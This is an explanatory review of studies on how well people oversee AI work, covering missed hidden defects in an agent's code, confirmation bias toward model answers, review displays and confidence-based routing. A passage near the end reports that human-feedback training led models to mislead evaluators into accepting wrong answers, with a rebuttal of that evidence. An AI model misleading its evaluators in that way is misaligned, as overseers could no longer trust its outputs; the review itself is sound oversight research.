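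AI reviewers of formal statements don't always have a way to express doubt. One prompt in *LeanReviewBench* (2026), a test of whether AI systems can spot bad translations, allows only "aligned" or "misaligned". *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) uses a better form for oversight. The AI reviewer must say whether the formal version contains a particular kind of error, and if it isn't confident, it also flags the item for review. For statements with known errors, researchers could calculate abstention recall directly from these answers.

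## Reviewers who miss errors without knowing it

A reviewer has no reason to press a "can't judge" button over an error they haven't noticed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often people miss errors when they check an AI coding agent's work. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, some of whom had realised they weren't checking properly only after something went wrong. One said it "snapped me out of it" when an AI cited an article that didn't exist. The researchers then hid defects in an agent's code and recorded how 36 other people checked it.

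### Hidden defects in an AI agent's code

Each participant completed six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced correct code for one task, code with a hidden defect for another and code that failed visibly for the third. Participants had to run automatic checks before submitting the code, and code with a hidden defect passed them. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. When code failed visibly, a comment explained the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the final code met every requirement.

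Participants readily spotted the visible failures, as expected, since they couldn't submit code that failed the checks. But they fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained, they rated their confidence 4 or 5. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. The paper reports these averages only for tasks with hidden defects, so it doesn't show how confident participants were in code that was correct from the start.

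| Task | Hidden defect | Fixed | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people who attend a second class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's status | Uses the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Build a waiting list | Uses the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
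| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

The share of defects people fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, while their average confidence varied by less than one point. They were most confident on the task where they did best, but least confident on the task where they did second best. Almost everyone failed on the class times, which someone looking only at the confidence ratings would not have guessed.

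### Many checks, but few that could reveal the defect

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but often what they did could not have revealed the defect. In the billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a balance above zero and know that something was wrong.

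| How far the checking got | Cases | Defect fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the required checks | 6 | No |
| General checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 | No |
| A test of a relevant risk that couldn't reveal this defect | 5 | No |
| A test that revealed the defect, but the participant misread the result | 5 | No |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 | No |
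| The participant recognised the defect through a relevant test and fixed it | 26 | Yes |
| The participant fixed the defect another way, such as by reading the code | 2 | Yes |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced a result that showed the defect. One participant said of the tests and the required checks that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were more informative than their confidence, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. The sixteen people who fixed one hidden defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. Comparing ratings between people was much less useful, because some people give higher ratings than others. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with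 the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Finding the defect may partly explain both differences, since fixing it takes time and probably makes people feel thorough. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably separate successes from failures.

### What an abstention button would have caught

The study offered no abstention option. Participants moved on when the checks had passed and they were satisfied with the code. But their confidence ratings allow a rough estimate of the effect an abstention option would have had. If everyone with a confidence of 3 or below had answered "can't judge", they would have abstained in 9 of the 43 failures, an abstention recall of 21%. The other 34 would have remained silent errors.

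A real button might have done better or worse than this, because it could prompt some people to look harder and let others give up sooner. It would still depend on people noticing a reason for doubt, and in 39 of the 43 failures they hadn't recognised the defect. When a reviewer's tests all pass, the screen looks the same whether the code is correct or the defect lies outside the tests. The button would have been most useful in the four cases where people recognised a defect but couldn't fix it.

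AI overseers can have the same weakness. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), one model's confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

### Evaluators who know that the model is sometimes wrong

People might catch more errors if they knew how often to expect them. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which participants knew that a language model was usually but not always right.

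In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. For each one, they gave an initial answer with a probability, discussed the question with the model and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

Participants got 55% of the questions right on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have got 75% right by accepting the model's answer every time. The probability they gave to the model's answer rose even when that answer was wrong, though the increase in log-odds was about half as large as when it was right. Based on the counts, participants finished with the right answer on about 82% of questions when the model was right and 38% when it was wrong.

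That 38% is 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the model had switched to the right answer. In 40, participants got it to contradict itself or pieced together the answer from its responses. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both options. This didn't significantly improve overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis, these participants did better than the others when the model was wrong. That is promising for structured debate, but it needs a study designed to test it.

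Participants in the second study had far more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer and argument from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. The group with the list got 73% right and the group without it got 74%. After about 16 hours of research per person, neither group did better than it would have by accepting every GPT-4 answer.

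The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, though it raised their confidence in right answers more. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and confirming each one may have made people more confident in the conclusion. If so, people would probably have used a "can't judge" button to flag fewer wrong answers after the research than before it.

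Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers and got 73% right on average. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study, but two others scored 50% and 58%. This group is too small to show whether seeing the AI's answer holds back the best researchers.

### A more hopeful result and its reanalysis

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. This suggested that people could supervise a model that knew more than they did. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suggest that many participants simply gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

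This strategy can work without any ability to judge the model's reasoning. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a person knows 20 of the answers, including 8 that the model gets wrong. If the person uses those 20 answers and accepts the model's for the rest, they score 78. The advantage comes entirely from the 8 facts the model lacked, so it shrinks as models learn more.

The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy. They may have had longer conversations about harder questions, which would also produce lower accuracy. The explanation also doesn't fit the other half of the 2022 study, in which people and the model again did better together, this time on questions about a long text. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may contribute skills that differ from the model's on that task.

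### Displays and explanations that raise confidence

Developers often try to help reviewers by explaining what the AI did. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are short automatic tests of what a function returns. One function returned the elements that two lists share, without repeats. An incorrect assertion for it looked plausible but rejected the right result if an element appeared twice in the first list.

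The programmers judged 74% of correct assertions correctly, but only 49% of incorrect ones, which is about chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. In most trials they saw an explanation of the assertion in ordinary English. These explanations didn't improve accuracy overall. People did worse with poor explanations than with good ones, yet poor explanations raised their average confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 without an explanation.

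In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to design a better display for reviewing the work of a web-browsing AI agent. In two preliminary studies, people found the agent's long list of actions tiring to review and missed small but important errors. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The new display therefore listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the relevant screenshots.

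Twelve employees of a technology company tested the final version. Each judged some of the agent's answers with the old display and some with the new one, and half the answers were wrong. Their accuracy was 72.9% with the old display and 77.1% with the new one, a difference too small to be meaningful. Their average confidence rose from 4.17 to 4.60 out of 7.

The published averages are detailed enough to work out how many judgements of each kind people made:

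| Judgement | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers that people accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average confidence when they accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display didn't help people catch more errors, and the small gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. The new display also seems to have made people's confidence less informative. With the old display, people were noticeably less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a confidence threshold of about 4 could have sent many of the wrong answers for a second look. With the new display, they were slightly more confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the right ones. There were only 11 missed errors per display,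 so this pattern needs checking in a larger study.

One possible cause is the green check marks beside the requirements. The researchers based these marks on the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a check mark. However, people who caught an error did so faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271.

Training a model for evaluators' approval can likewise lead them to accept a larger share of wrong answers, which would move errors from items they abstain on to items they judge with confidence. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that such training made people accept wrong answers more often, by 24.1% on a reading test and 18.3% on programming problems. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*,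 found major bugs in the training set-up, and no evidence for the effect after correcting one of the experiments. They don't dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the same kind of training raised the share of replies with a perfect rating to more than 80% and made misleading language more common.

### Journal editors and quiz players

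Expertise doesn't necessarily make confidence more informative. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) asked 48 editors and editorial board members of management journals to read summaries of research ideas and judge which of four tiers of journal had published each resulting paper. Over 384 ratings, their average accuracy was 36.2%, compared with 25% by chance. Neither their confidence nor their familiarity with the topic predicted whether they were right.

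The answer key is partly to blame, because a journal's prestige is an imperfect measure of an idea's quality. The summaries also left out the methods and results that editors normally see. Yet some papers seem easier to assign to the right tier than others. Gong and colleagues trained small language models on thousands of earlier papers and their journal tiers, and the models were more confident when they were right. In management the difference was only about 7 percentage points, but the experts' ratings showed no difference that large.

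Experienced quiz players, on the other hand, are fairly good at knowing when to answer. For *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) held live competitions in which a moderator read out increasingly easy clues, and teams of people or language models buzzed when ready to answer. A right answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 5. Not buzzing is a kind of abstention, because the player waits for more evidence. If there were no more clues and no opponents, a player following Chow's rule would answer whenever their chance of being right exceeded one third. In a real match, waiting brings more clues, but the other team may answer first.

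To separate what players knew from whether they chose to buzz, the researchers also asked 15 players to write down a guess after every clue and say whether they would have buzzed. For most of each question, players with a right guess chose to buzz more than half the time, while the models did so less than 45% of the time. Players were also typically less likely than the models to buzz with a wrong guess. Many human teams did better than the models at buzzing when right and holding back when wrong, even though most of the people knew fewer answers.

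The best model tested was GPT-4o, so this result is no longer good evidence about how people compare with AI. It does show that people's decisions to answer or wait can help predict whether they are right. Skill varied widely even among these experienced players, so the result may not extend to ordinary evaluators.

### Routing items by confidence

If people's confidence is informative but poorly calibrated, an organiser can recalibrate it and then give each item to whichever evaluator is more likely to be right. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* with GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people without specialist training. The 1,586 questions covered specialist knowledge, factual searches, long documents and deception detection. The researchers used 40% of the questions to recalibrate the confidence ratings and set the routing thresholds,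 and tested the system on the other 952.

The correction cut the average gap between people's confidence and their accuracy from 15.8 percentage points to 3.8. But the best routing got 69.3% of the questions right, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone and 49.9% for a majority vote of people. The 0.4-point gain over the AI alone is about four questions, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from chance.

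Part of the reason is that the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect routing would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The router achieved a net gain of about four correct answers out of a possible 85.

The other reason is that calibrated confidence may still not identify the right items. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The corrected human ratings scored 0.222, only a little better than the 0.25 that someone would get by saying "50%" to every question. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing, which is worrying because these questions are the closest to what an overseer of advanced AI would have to judge.

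Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers on the questions where it was least confident. This raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. People improved by 17.4 percentage points when the AI's own answer was right, but by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, when it was wrong. The help therefore mostly led people to adopt answers the AI had already got right.

An earlier fact-checking study by Rishub Jain and colleagues found a larger gain from combining people and AI, with accuracy rising from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%. People alone scored 80.6%, 7 points behind the AI, compared with 19 points behind in the 2026 study. Routing can help more when people are nearly as accurate as the AI and make different mistakes.

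### What makes confidence informative

Feedback could explain why quiz players judge better than the other evaluators. They learn at once whether each answer was right, and they have had this feedback on a great many questions. An editor may never find out that a rejected paper was good, and a programmer may not hear about a defect until long after approving the code.

In the coding study, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first round, and the share of hidden defects participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second. Participants were no more likely to run extra checks, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results more often. Their average confidence on these tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Confidence matched performance more closely in the second round only because performance had improved, and it still didn't show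 which defects people had missed. Everyone received the feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

Visible failures seem to make people more careful for a short time at most. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. Overall, participants did about equally well on hidden defects before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%).

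Knowing the subject helps people find errors, but little evidence suggests that it makes them aware of the ones they miss. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, yet beginners weren't correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents didn't affect how many defects people fixed. The journal editors knew their field well, but their confidence was still uninformative.

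Penalties for wrong answers probably matter too, since a quiz player who buzzes carelessly loses points. But incentives alone don't seem to be enough. Some freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second study earned a $15 bonus for each right answer, and their confidence in the model's wrong answers still rose as they researched.

The task may also matter. A quiz player has to produce an answer and often knows when nothing comes to mind, but a reviewer starts with a plausible-looking answer and gets no such warning if they overlook a flaw. This can't be the whole explanation, because people in Recchia and colleagues' first study weren't much better at judging the answers they gave before talking to the model. They were right 60% of the time when they said they were doing more than guessing, compared with 55% overall.

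No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time. A software company could test feedback first by hiding known defects in ordinary code reviews and telling a random half of its reviewers as soon as they miss one. If feedback makes the difference, those reviewers should gradually become less confident when they miss a defect than when they judge code correctly. If they only find more defects, as in the coding study, the company still won't know which of their approvals to doubt.
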